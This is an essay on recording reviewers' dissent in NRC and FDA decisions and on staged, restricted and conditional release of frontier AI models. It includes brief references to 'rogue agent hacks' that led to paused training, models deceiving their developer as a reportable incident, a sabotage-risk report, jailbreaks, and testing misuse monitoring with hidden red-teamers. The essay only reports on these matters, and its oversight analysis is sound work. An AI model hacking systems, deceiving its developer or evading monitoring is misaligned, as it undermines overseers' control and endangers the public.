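Combining reviewers' estimates can lose the one objection that should have stopped a release. Recording dissent can preserve it. The reviewer writes down the objection, it goes into the decision file, and someone has to answer it in writing. American nuclear and drug regulators have used versions of this process for decades. They have overruled dissenters in some well-known cases, but the records let outsiders judge whether the regulators were right.

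### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse to concur with a document before the agency issues it, or file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. Management Directive 10.158 covers non-concurrence (NRC, 2020), and Management Directive 10.159 covers differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023).

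| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document | Most employees, and contractors |
| Who evaluates it | A coordinator, whom a senior manager above the document's signer selects | A panel, normally of three people |
| Who decides | The senior manager | Usually the head of the office that issued the position |
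| Time allowed | The document's own schedule, with extensions | A goal of 135 business days |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can later file a differing opinion | For employees only, to the executive director or the commissioners, with a goal of 77 business days |
| Publication | Managers decide | Managers decide |

An employee who plans to non-concur must normally try to settle the matter informally first. They then fill in the first part of a form with their reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and the alternative they would prefer. Their supervisor comments in the second part. If the dissenter asks for a written answer, the coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with them and writes an evaluation in the third part, detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. Otherwise, the senior manager need only sign to confirm having considered the objection.

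Everyone else on the document's approval list then sees the form and can withdraw their own approval. The dissenter cannot veto the document, but except in rare cases the signer may not issue it until the evaluation is complete. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form must go with it.

Employees can also ask to be removed from the approval list, and the official copy of the document then does not mention them. Their supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement, but nobody has to answer it in writing. This option is easier for a nervous employee but much less useful to anyone who later wants to know what went wrong.

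A panel gives a differing opinion a more independent review. The dissenter can suggest panel members, and the panel should normally include one of those people. The chair usually comes from another office, and where possible, members should not have helped form the disputed position. The dissenter's qualifications and motives should not affect the review. The panel aims to report within 75 business days, and the decision-maker then has 30 to respond.

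The process's weak point is that the panel's findings do not bind the decision-maker, who usually runs the office being challenged. Only an appeal takes the decision out of that office. The agency keeps the case file for 30 years and posts closed cases on an internal website. Dissenters can ask for public release, with their names removed if they like, but managers make the final decision, subject to freedom of information law.

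### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, the NRC's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California for five years, used both procedures over the same issue. In 2011 the plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported that three nearby faults could shake the site harder than the design earthquake that Peck considered the basis of the plant's licence. That earthquake had a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g (40% of the acceleration of gravity).

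The plant also had an analysis of a larger, 0.75 g earthquake on the Hosgri fault, and the new estimates fell below that level. But the Hosgri analysis used more lenient methods, so it predicted less stress on the equipment than the original analysis did for a smaller earthquake. The dispute was about which analysis PG&E had to satisfy.

In *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, Peck (2014) describes how PG&E then used the Hosgri method to conclude that its safety equipment would still work. Peck twice drafted a violation against that conclusion for his inspection reports, and regional managers twice removed it. He then non-concurred with his own report. The agency replied that it lacked the information to complete the assessment until it had ruled on PG&E's request to change the licence. In 2012 its technical reviewers found the Hosgri method unsuitable for that purpose, and PG&E withdrew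 the request, which undercut the agency's reply.

Peck filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013, recommending that both reactors be shut down until PG&E amended the licence. According to an NRC memo (2013), the decision was due by 29 November under the 120-day goal at the time. The panel finished in May 2014. It counted the Hosgri earthquake as part of the plant's design basis and therefore found that PG&E had met every requirement.

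Peck asked the panel's chair for the basis of that view. The chair cited a section of the plant's safety report that PG&E had revised in September 2013, after Peck filed his opinion. Peck believed the revision itself required a licence amendment, so he considered the reasoning circular.

Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director, rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. According to New Times, a local newspaper, his reason was that Peck had "narrowly defined the licensing basis" by leaving out the Hosgri evaluation. That shows where the two men disagreed, but Peck complained that nobody had shown him which part of the licence application he had misread, although he had supplied the relevant pages.

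The case is limited evidence that the plant was dangerous. Blood (2014), in *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown*, reported that the agency concluded the plant posed no immediate or significant safety concern, and Peck's own opinion had not identified one. Peck argued that running the plant outside its licence eroded safety margins, and compared this with Fukushima, where a seismologist had warned in 2004 that the sea wall was too low.

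The Associated Press had already obtained Peck's opinion and reported on it in August. The NRC published the full case file on 10 September, the day after Satorius's decision, because Peck wanted it released. In its *Petition for Review* (2014), filed in October, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to overturn the agency's acceptance of the revised safety report, saying it could not have known about the revision before the file came out. The dissent did not change the agency's decision, but it made outsiders aware that the agency had accepted the revised report.

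### How often dissent works, and what it costs the dissenter

No reliable figure seems to exist for how often a dissent changes an NRC decision. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both of its dissent procedures for the agency and rejected the number of filings as a measure of success, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Many interviewees agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to speak and get an answer.

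That is a reasonable view of how to treat employees, but a poor test of whether the procedures make reactors safer. The NRC could come closer to a useful figure by counting the outcomes on its non-concurrence forms, which record whether the dissenter eventually agreed, accepted some changes but still objected, or continued to object entirely. The count would miss disagreements that staff settle informally, which may be most of them, but it would show how often a formal objection altered a document.

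The evidence on reprisal is better, though still disputed. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) cites a 2015 survey of NRC staff in which only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who suffered a negative reaction within the previous year for raising a differing view. The NRC's own study, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal may stop people from speaking, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive.

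These findings are compatible. Lochbaum notes that although the study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, hundreds of colleagues can hear about a single case. Also, some of the 32% who did not say they felt safe may have had no opinion. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions, every respondent reported negative consequences, but there may have been only one respondent. Lochbaum estimates that people file fewer than a dozen such opinions a year, so anyone who files one is conspicuous.

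Neither directive appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. However, a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months or less for decisions on new reactors, which could leave managers less room to extend a schedule for a dissent. In August, the NRC (2025) removed references to its union agreement from the rules for its directives, in line with another executive order. The union had been hearing from employees who feared retaliation.

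The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continue to match its response to each issue's safety significance. That would keep a minor complaint from taking months of work. But someone has to judge the significance before the review starts, and that person may share the assumption the dissenter is challenging.

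### Disagreement in the FDA's decision files

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to record disagreement in its file on any significant decision. The file must contain the recommendations of the employees responsible for the decision, and must show significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Anyone working on the matter can add a signed memo, which nobody may later alter or remove. An employee can also ask for a supervisor's review, and a scientific dispute can go through an agency board to the commissioner.

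A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its main reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. If a senior official rejected the reviewers' conclusions, the FDA must include an explanation. The law also bars managers from changing a scientific review once it is final. Reviews of rejected drugs mostly stay private, though in 2025 the FDA began publishing many of its rejection letters.

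The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in 2016 left an unusually full record. The drug treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The main trial involved only 12 boys. In April 2016, outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the manufacturer, Sarepta, had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to make a benefit reasonably likely. They also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the trial had not proved the drug effective. In later measurements on 12 other patients, dystrophin rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44%.

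Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen although Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, had written against approval. She judged that even a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a deadly disease. Unger appealed her decision and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" that would give families false hope. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the appeal board and warned that approval could discourage the development of better treatments.

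The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement in September 2016. The FDA then published her reasons, Unger's appeal, Borio's report and Califf's decision, so readers can see who held which view and when each objection was overruled. Eteplirsen stayed on the American market, but European regulators refused to approve it in 2018.

The FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, despite objections from its advisers and a senior official. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail, then found a benefit in one of them after analysing more data. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. Sylva Collins, then head of the FDA's statistics office, wrote that the evidence was insufficient for any kind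 of approval.

Senior officials, including Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the drug centre, approved aducanumab in June 2021. They reasoned that because the drug cleared amyloid plaque from the brain, it was reasonably likely to slow the disease. At the November meeting, the FDA had told the advisers that it was not using amyloid in this way, so they had voted on a different argument from the one that led to approval. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted payment largely to patients in trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

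Peck had a similar problem, because the panel cited a safety report that PG&E had revised after he filed his opinion. An objection is much easier to dismiss if the decision-maker can change the argument after critics have finished. Critics should see the final grounds for a decision and have a chance to respond before anyone acts on it.

### What AI companies record

A record of dissent is most useful if the dissenter writes it before the decision, the decision-maker reads and answers it, the dissenter keeps their job, and outsiders can eventually see the exchange. AI companies meet only some of these conditions.

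| | NRC non-concurrence | FDA drug review | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes before the decision | Yes | Yes | Before approval of a Risk Report, though the model may already be in use | The advisory group's recommendation normally does |
| Gets a written answer | If the dissenter asks | Yes | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |
| Reaches the decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, and then the board and the Trust | The recommendation does; no stated rule for minority views |
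| Has protection from reprisal | Federal law and agency policy | Federal law and agency policy | State law, and company policy for reports of breaches | State law and company policy |
| Becomes public | If managers agree | Yes, if the FDA approves a new drug | No promise | No promise |

Anthropic comes closest to the regulators in getting objections to the people in charge. Internal feedback on a Risk Report goes to the executives who approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy doesn't require anyone to answer it. The company may revise the report in response, which is useful. But critics who don't see the new version before approval could end up in the same position as the FDA's advisers.

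Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance has firmer rules. The company must investigate each report promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, and may tell the public.

The same part of the policy protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. Okafor disputes a judgement and has no breach to report, so gets the weaker of the two routes.

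OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, without the most sensitive details. They can report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns, and the company has an anonymous hotline. None of this guarantees that a member who disagrees with the group's recommendation can attach a dissent to it. OpenAI's leadership might therefore see a recommendation that looks unanimous and not learn how closely divided the group was.

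California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

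This law would help Okafor in an extreme case, but it does not cover contractors, many other employees or disclosures to the press. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real. The law requires status updates but not a reasoned reply, so a company could comply by telling Okafor every month that it was looking into the matter.

No AI company appears to have published a reviewer's dissent from a decision to release a model. Anthropic came closest in October 2025, when it published an internal team's critique of its pilot report on sabotage risk. The team questioned parts of the argument but accepted the overall conclusion. METR has disagreed more strongly in its published reviews, but it is an outside reviewer.

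Staff who disagree have instead resigned in public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. David Robinson left in 2026 and complained about the company's culture. Such statements reach far more people than a memo, but they usually come too late to affect the decision in question and leave out confidential evidence. The company can answer in general terms, and it loses the person best placed to spot the same problem next time. By contrast, Peck still worked for the NRC, as an instructor, when the agency published his case file.

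### Objections to recording dissent

Managers can treat dissent as a formality, thanking the author, filling in the form and doing what they had already planned. Peck went through three rounds, and the agency upheld its position each time. Requiring the answer to identify the mistaken step in the dissenter's argument would make dissent harder to treat this way. If Okafor wrote that real attackers have more than six weeks, Ruiz would have to give a reason to think the extra time makes little difference, or name the safeguard that covers it. Ruiz could still be wrong, but a later reviewer could check that answer against what happened.

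The NRC's process for differing opinions is also too slow for release decisions. Its goal is 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, which is much longer than the usual gap between major AI models. Non-concurrence suits these decisions better because the answer follows the document's schedule and everyone who has approved the document can reconsider. A company could use the slower panel for disputes that recur from one model to the next, such as whether it underestimates how persistent attackers are.

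Publication may make people less candid. A reviewer who expects journalists to read an objection might soften it, or leave a tentative worry unwritten. To reduce this risk, the NRC lets dissenters ask for their names to be left out of the public version, and the FDA names officials in the approval package only with their consent. In a comparison of agencies, Harrison credits the FDA with better staff survey results after it made differing opinions more visible. This is some evidence against the concern that openness silences people, but it is weak because it comes from a single line in a benchmarking exercise.

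Fear of lawsuits is a more serious obstacle for a company. If an attacker used a model as Okafor had predicted, victims' lawyers would show a jury the memo, so executives may discourage staff from writing such warnings down. But a court can often obtain internal messages anyway, and a careful written answer could show that the company took the warning seriously. The NRC's forms, such as the one in Peck's case (NRC, *Non-Concurrence Process*, 2014), also state that the dissenter's and supervisor's sections are personal opinions and that only the agency's evaluation is its official position.

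Legislators could also limit the use of records of dissent in court. Most American states already do this for hospital peer reviews, so that doctors will criticise one another's work honestly. But victims might then lose their best evidence of negligence. A narrower rule could protect the dissent while letting courts see the underlying test results.

AI companies also differ from public agencies in that they have trade secrets, no general duty to explain themselves to citizens, and employees who are usually easier to dismiss than civil servants. The ease of dismissal strengthens the case for formally protecting staff who dissent. Staff who hear of dismissals like those of Korbak and his colleagues at OpenAI can become more careful about dissenting even if they don't know who was right.

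Trade secrets are a better reason to redact a record of dissent than to withhold it entirely. The FDA publishes drug companies' data with the confidential parts removed, and an AI company could do the same with a two-page exchange between Okafor and Ruiz. If the objection described a working jailbreak, the company could withhold that passage until it had fixed the weakness and publish the rest when it released the model.

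## Conditional, staged and restricted release

Ruiz could answer Okafor's written objection by changing the release, for example by giving the model to a dozen vetted laboratories for three months. Few strangers would then have access to it, and Okafor could read the logs before anyone decided on a wider release. Okafor would still have to judge how much three months of use by a dozen friendly laboratories could show.

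### The options between yes and no

| Option | Risk it removes | Evidence it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Most misuse by strangers | How useful the model is, and how it behaves in real work | Thieves can take over a vetted account |
| Reduced capability | The most dangerous help, while the restriction holds | How much harmless work the restriction blocks | A filter hides an ability without removing it |
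| Usage caps | Attacks that need many answers | What normal use looks like, so that odd accounts stand out | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Time limit | A trial that becomes permanent because nobody ends it | A fresh review at each renewal | Harm can come before the date |
| Wider access in steps | A hidden fault reaching everyone at once | Incident rates in a growing group | Later users may differ from earlier ones |
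| Hold | All misuse by outside users | Test results, but nothing about outside use | Theft and misuse by insiders remain possible, and defenders have to wait |

Each option suits some threats better than others. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 requests and the company caps each account at 50 a day. An attacker with one account needs 40 days, which gives the monitoring staff time to notice, but an attacker with ten accounts needs only four days. The cap does almost nothing against someone who wants a single working exploit.

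### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, promised a public report within 90 days, and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

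The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that the model helps defenders, but it is weak evidence of whether filters could stop criminals, because the partners needed the abilities that such filters would block. Anthropic planned to try its new cyber safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. This order is sensible because a failure would do less damage, but attackers also have less reason to work hard on a weaker model. The trial could therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they would be on Mythos.

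On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

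Every new organisation is another place where an intruder could steal access. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account. The yearly chance that at least one loses control is 11% with a dozen organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Strict security requirements can lower the 1%, but the company would have to keep lowering it as the list grew to stop the total risk from rising.

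Vetting also controls who uses a model better than it controls what they do with it. The Center for AI Safety cited a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a defensive project, although a government may well consider its own attacks legitimate.

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it wrote that general access to Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, which had similar abilities and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the model as safe for general use and reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic may have finished its testing that week, or its earlier statement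 may already have been out of date. If Anthropic had published in April what the safeguards had to achieve, readers could have checked whether they achieved it.

Since the government lifted its June restriction on Fable, Anthropic has continued to offer Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users. It released the latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Reviewers can then examine that data if they later suspect misuse.

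### Trusted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two levels. Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, while Red also covers simulated attacks. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security research, to a few Red customers. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. The reported schedule depends on time, not on results from the first customers.

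Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 previously unknown flaws. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer whom OpenAI vetted for Sol could therefore do far more damage with the new model, so OpenAI should recheck old approvals before extending them to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help keep the model out of other people's systems, but not when a customer sets a malicious scope.

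Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Google can also exempt releases to "a small number of trusted testers" from its full capability assessment, as long as its governance function would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a dangerous level. For the highest levels, that judgement must include a safety case.

Assuming the worst about an untested model is sound. It is also practical, because a company often needs outside testers to find out what a model can do. But Google sets no maximum for a "small number" and no deadline for ending the testers' access. Ten people in a supervised laboratory and 500 employees of partner companies might both qualify.

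The companies' main argument for restricted access is that withholding a model completely would waste time that defenders need. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, restricted access gives defenders only a short time to repair software.

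### What a clean trial shows

Suppose 1,000 vetted users work with a model for three months and nobody causes an incident. By the 3/*n* rule, the company can be fairly confident that the three-month incident rate for people like them is below 0.3% per user. It then opens the model to a million unvetted users. Even if the new users behaved like the vetted ones, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 incidents in the next three months.

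Strangers will not behave exactly like the vetted users in a trial, because the company chose those users for being unlikely to cause harm. If one stranger in 10,000 is hostile, a release to a million strangers would include about 100 hostile users. Even a trial of 1,000 people picked at random would have about a 90% chance of including none. A trial shorter than six months also cannot reveal an attack that takes six months to prepare.

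Expanding access in smaller steps limits the damage if the incident rate is higher than it looks. After *n* users without an incident, a new group of 2*n* similar users should cause no more than about six incidents on average, and a group of 10*n* no more than about 30. Moving straight from 1,000 users to a million raises that limit to about 3,000. Each step should also include some of the kinds of people the next step would admit. Before a general release, for example, the company could let in a few thousand members of the public under close monitoring.

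Thirty incidents might be tolerable if each is a leaked password, but not if one could cause an epidemic. A company cannot learn the rate of catastrophic misuse by waiting for catastrophes, so it has to watch for earlier signs, such as attempted jailbreaks, stolen accounts and slow responses to alerts.

The company can also test its monitoring by hiding red-teamers among the vetted users. If it hides 20 without telling the monitoring staff, and the staff catch all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attackers they would miss is 14%. This result is better evidence of how the monitoring would cope with hostile strangers than data from 1,000 honest users, provided the red-teamers are as skilled and careful as real attackers.

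### Utah's numbered gates

A medical pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can tie each loosening of control to a number. In October 2026, the state began to let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

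| Patients | What the physician does | Evidence from a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | Error rate probably below 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Error rate probably below 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The bounds in the last column come from the 3/*n* rule. They are loose, but an unsuitable acne cream rarely does lasting damage and a doctor can change it. Such small samples are reasonable because the list of treatments is short. The same gates would be far too weak for a system that could prescribe opioids, or for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

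The order of the checks is also well chosen. In the first stage, the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. In the second, some mistakes will reach patients, but someone should find them soon afterwards. Weekly samples take less work but reveal problems more slowly. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one error would be 18% in a given week and 87% over ten weeks.

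An AI company could copy this structure. Staff could review every flagged conversation from the first 100 organisations before the model answered, review those from the next 400 within a day, and afterwards check a random sample. But the number of organisations only measures how much exposure the model has had, so the company also needs a limit on errors. Without one, the 501st organisation would get lighter supervision even if there had been serious problems with the first 500.

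### Conditional approval of drugs

Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases before the evidence is complete. Under this process, called accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit. Aducanumab reached the market this way, with its trial results due by 2030.

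Many of these trials run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated cancer-drug approvals that were more than five years old. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were unresolved. For 20 of the 46, trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better.

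The ten withdrawals are partly reassuring, because they show that the approvals really were conditional. But withdrawal can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal the next year. The manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

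A company earns money while its confirmatory trial is late and may lose the product when the trial ends, so it has little reason to hurry. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval and required companies to report progress about every six months. It also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

AI companies could adopt the same rule by hiring red-teamers and committing to specific tests before the first vetted user gets access. They would also need much shorter deadlines, because hardly anyone would still be using the model if the results took four years. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug in one respect, because the company can switch it off centrally. But by the time the results arrive, customers may have built products on the model, and they will object to its withdrawal, as Makena's manufacturer did.

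### What a good condition contains

Ruiz and Okafor could write their agreement like this:

- Twelve named laboratories may use the model until 31 March.
- By 15 March, five outside experts will each spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards that the company plans to use for a wider release. The safeguards pass if no expert gets sustained help on more than one of ten test tasks.
- Okafor certifies the result and can refuse to do so without Ruiz's consent.
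- If the safeguards fail, or the experts have not finished, the laboratories lose access on 31 March.

This condition has a measurable exit test, a date, an owner, and a default of withdrawal. The default gives Ruiz a reason to get the experts started in January. Without it, Ruiz would benefit from a late test, because the model would stay in use in the meantime. Making Okafor the owner matters because someone who wanted the launch would find it easier to call a poor result good enough.

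The test is meant to assess the safeguards for the next stage of release, which the twelve laboratories may never encounter. If the company gave them a version without filters and counted three months without incident as a pass, the result would show how those customers behaved, not whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic's pause of November 2026 meets only part of this standard. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The condition specifies what must improve, and its default is safe because new models stay unreleased in the meantime. But the quoted explanation contains no score, date or named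 owner, and "we believe" leaves Anthropic to decide when the classifiers are good enough.

Anthropic could publish a test without helping attackers. For example, it could require the new classifiers to withstand its automated red-teaming system for 48 hours without a serious breach in biology or cybersecurity. The company already runs such attacks, so the main drawback would be the embarrassment of failing in public. A fixed test might become too easy as attack tools improve, so Anthropic could set a new one for each generation of models before it sees the results.

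Anthropic also delayed training its next model, and some coverage, including Johnson's, conflates this delay with the release pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and that current models stay available. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety progress falls short. The release pause depends on the classifiers, so it could end before or after the training delay.

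Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period is easy to verify, but it ends on a set date whether or not the model has passed any test. The 14 days will help only if staff use them to look for problems and have the authority to extend the wait when they find one.

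Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach such thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under both proposals, someone would still have to define "sufficient" and "matching".

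### What reopens an approval

A company should specify in advance which events after release will reopen its decision.

**New jailbreaks.** One bad answer may need only a routine fix, but a public universal jailbreak removes the main reason for the approval, so the company should have a deadline for fixing it. If Ruiz's team misses a two-day deadline, it could send risky requests to a weaker model, lower the usage caps, or limit access to vetted users again. A company that widened access in steps can also go back one step, which harms fewer customers than a complete shutdown.

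Incidents can also justify a pause in development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Near misses deserve attention too, because the same fault might cause damage next time.

**Model upgrades.** A company may release several versions under one name, each slightly more capable. Google reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, which is a good baseline because small improvements add up. If each of ten upgrades improved performance by 5%, no single step would look large, but the tenth version would be 63% better than the one Google had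 assessed.

Google's criterion for when a model needs a new capability assessment would not catch an upgrade that weakened the model's refusals without making it more capable. A company should therefore repeat its jailbreak tests for every version, even when it has no reason to repeat the capability tests. It should also repeat the jailbreak tests when it gives an old model new tools, such as access to laboratory equipment.

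**Withdrawal.** Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that the release of models below a high safety standard "should be blocked or reversed". Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot reverse the release, enforce a cap or end a trial on a set date such as 31 March.

A developer that wants to release a model's weights can start with hosted access and learn from it. But the hosted trial provides little evidence about the model without filters or refusals, which is how downloaders could run it, so red-teamers would have to attack that version. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few restrictions that can remain in place after the weights are downloaded, though users may be able to restore that knowledge through further training.

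### Duties to report incidents

Reports from outside the company can trigger a reassessment that its staff would rather avoid. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

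Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have shorter deadlines for some events. They must send an initial report within two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days if there is a serious security breach such as stolen weights, and within ten days if a model is involved in a death. The deadline for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health or property, is 15 days.

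SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It usually won't cover a working jailbreak that has injured nobody, though Okafor would want to hear about one before the trial expanded. A company can require such reports in its contracts, for instance by obliging each vetted laboratory to report a stolen account within a day and any jailbreak within three days.

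The reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's incident response plan, which covers investigation and reporting to outsiders. Automated monitoring, staff and users can all raise an incident. Ruiz's company could send every serious report to Okafor as well as to the repair team, since engineers who fix a fault quickly may not ask whether it undermines the original approval.

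### Who is left out

Restricted access usually begins with large organisations. Most of Glasswing's eleven launch partners were among the world's biggest technology companies. There is a fair safety argument for this. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Large companies also tend to have security staff who can protect the model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

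Repairs made by organisations with access also help people who never get it. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in the kernel, a village school that runs Linux becomes safer when it installs the update. But Mythos cannot protect the school's own badly configured server unless someone uses the model there. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, or at most one for every thousand expected to need such tools.

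Smaller organisations can even be worse off for a while. When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not installed it. A hospital with two IT staff will probably take longer to install patches than JPMorganChase. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations predicted that defenders would be overwhelmed in the near term because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

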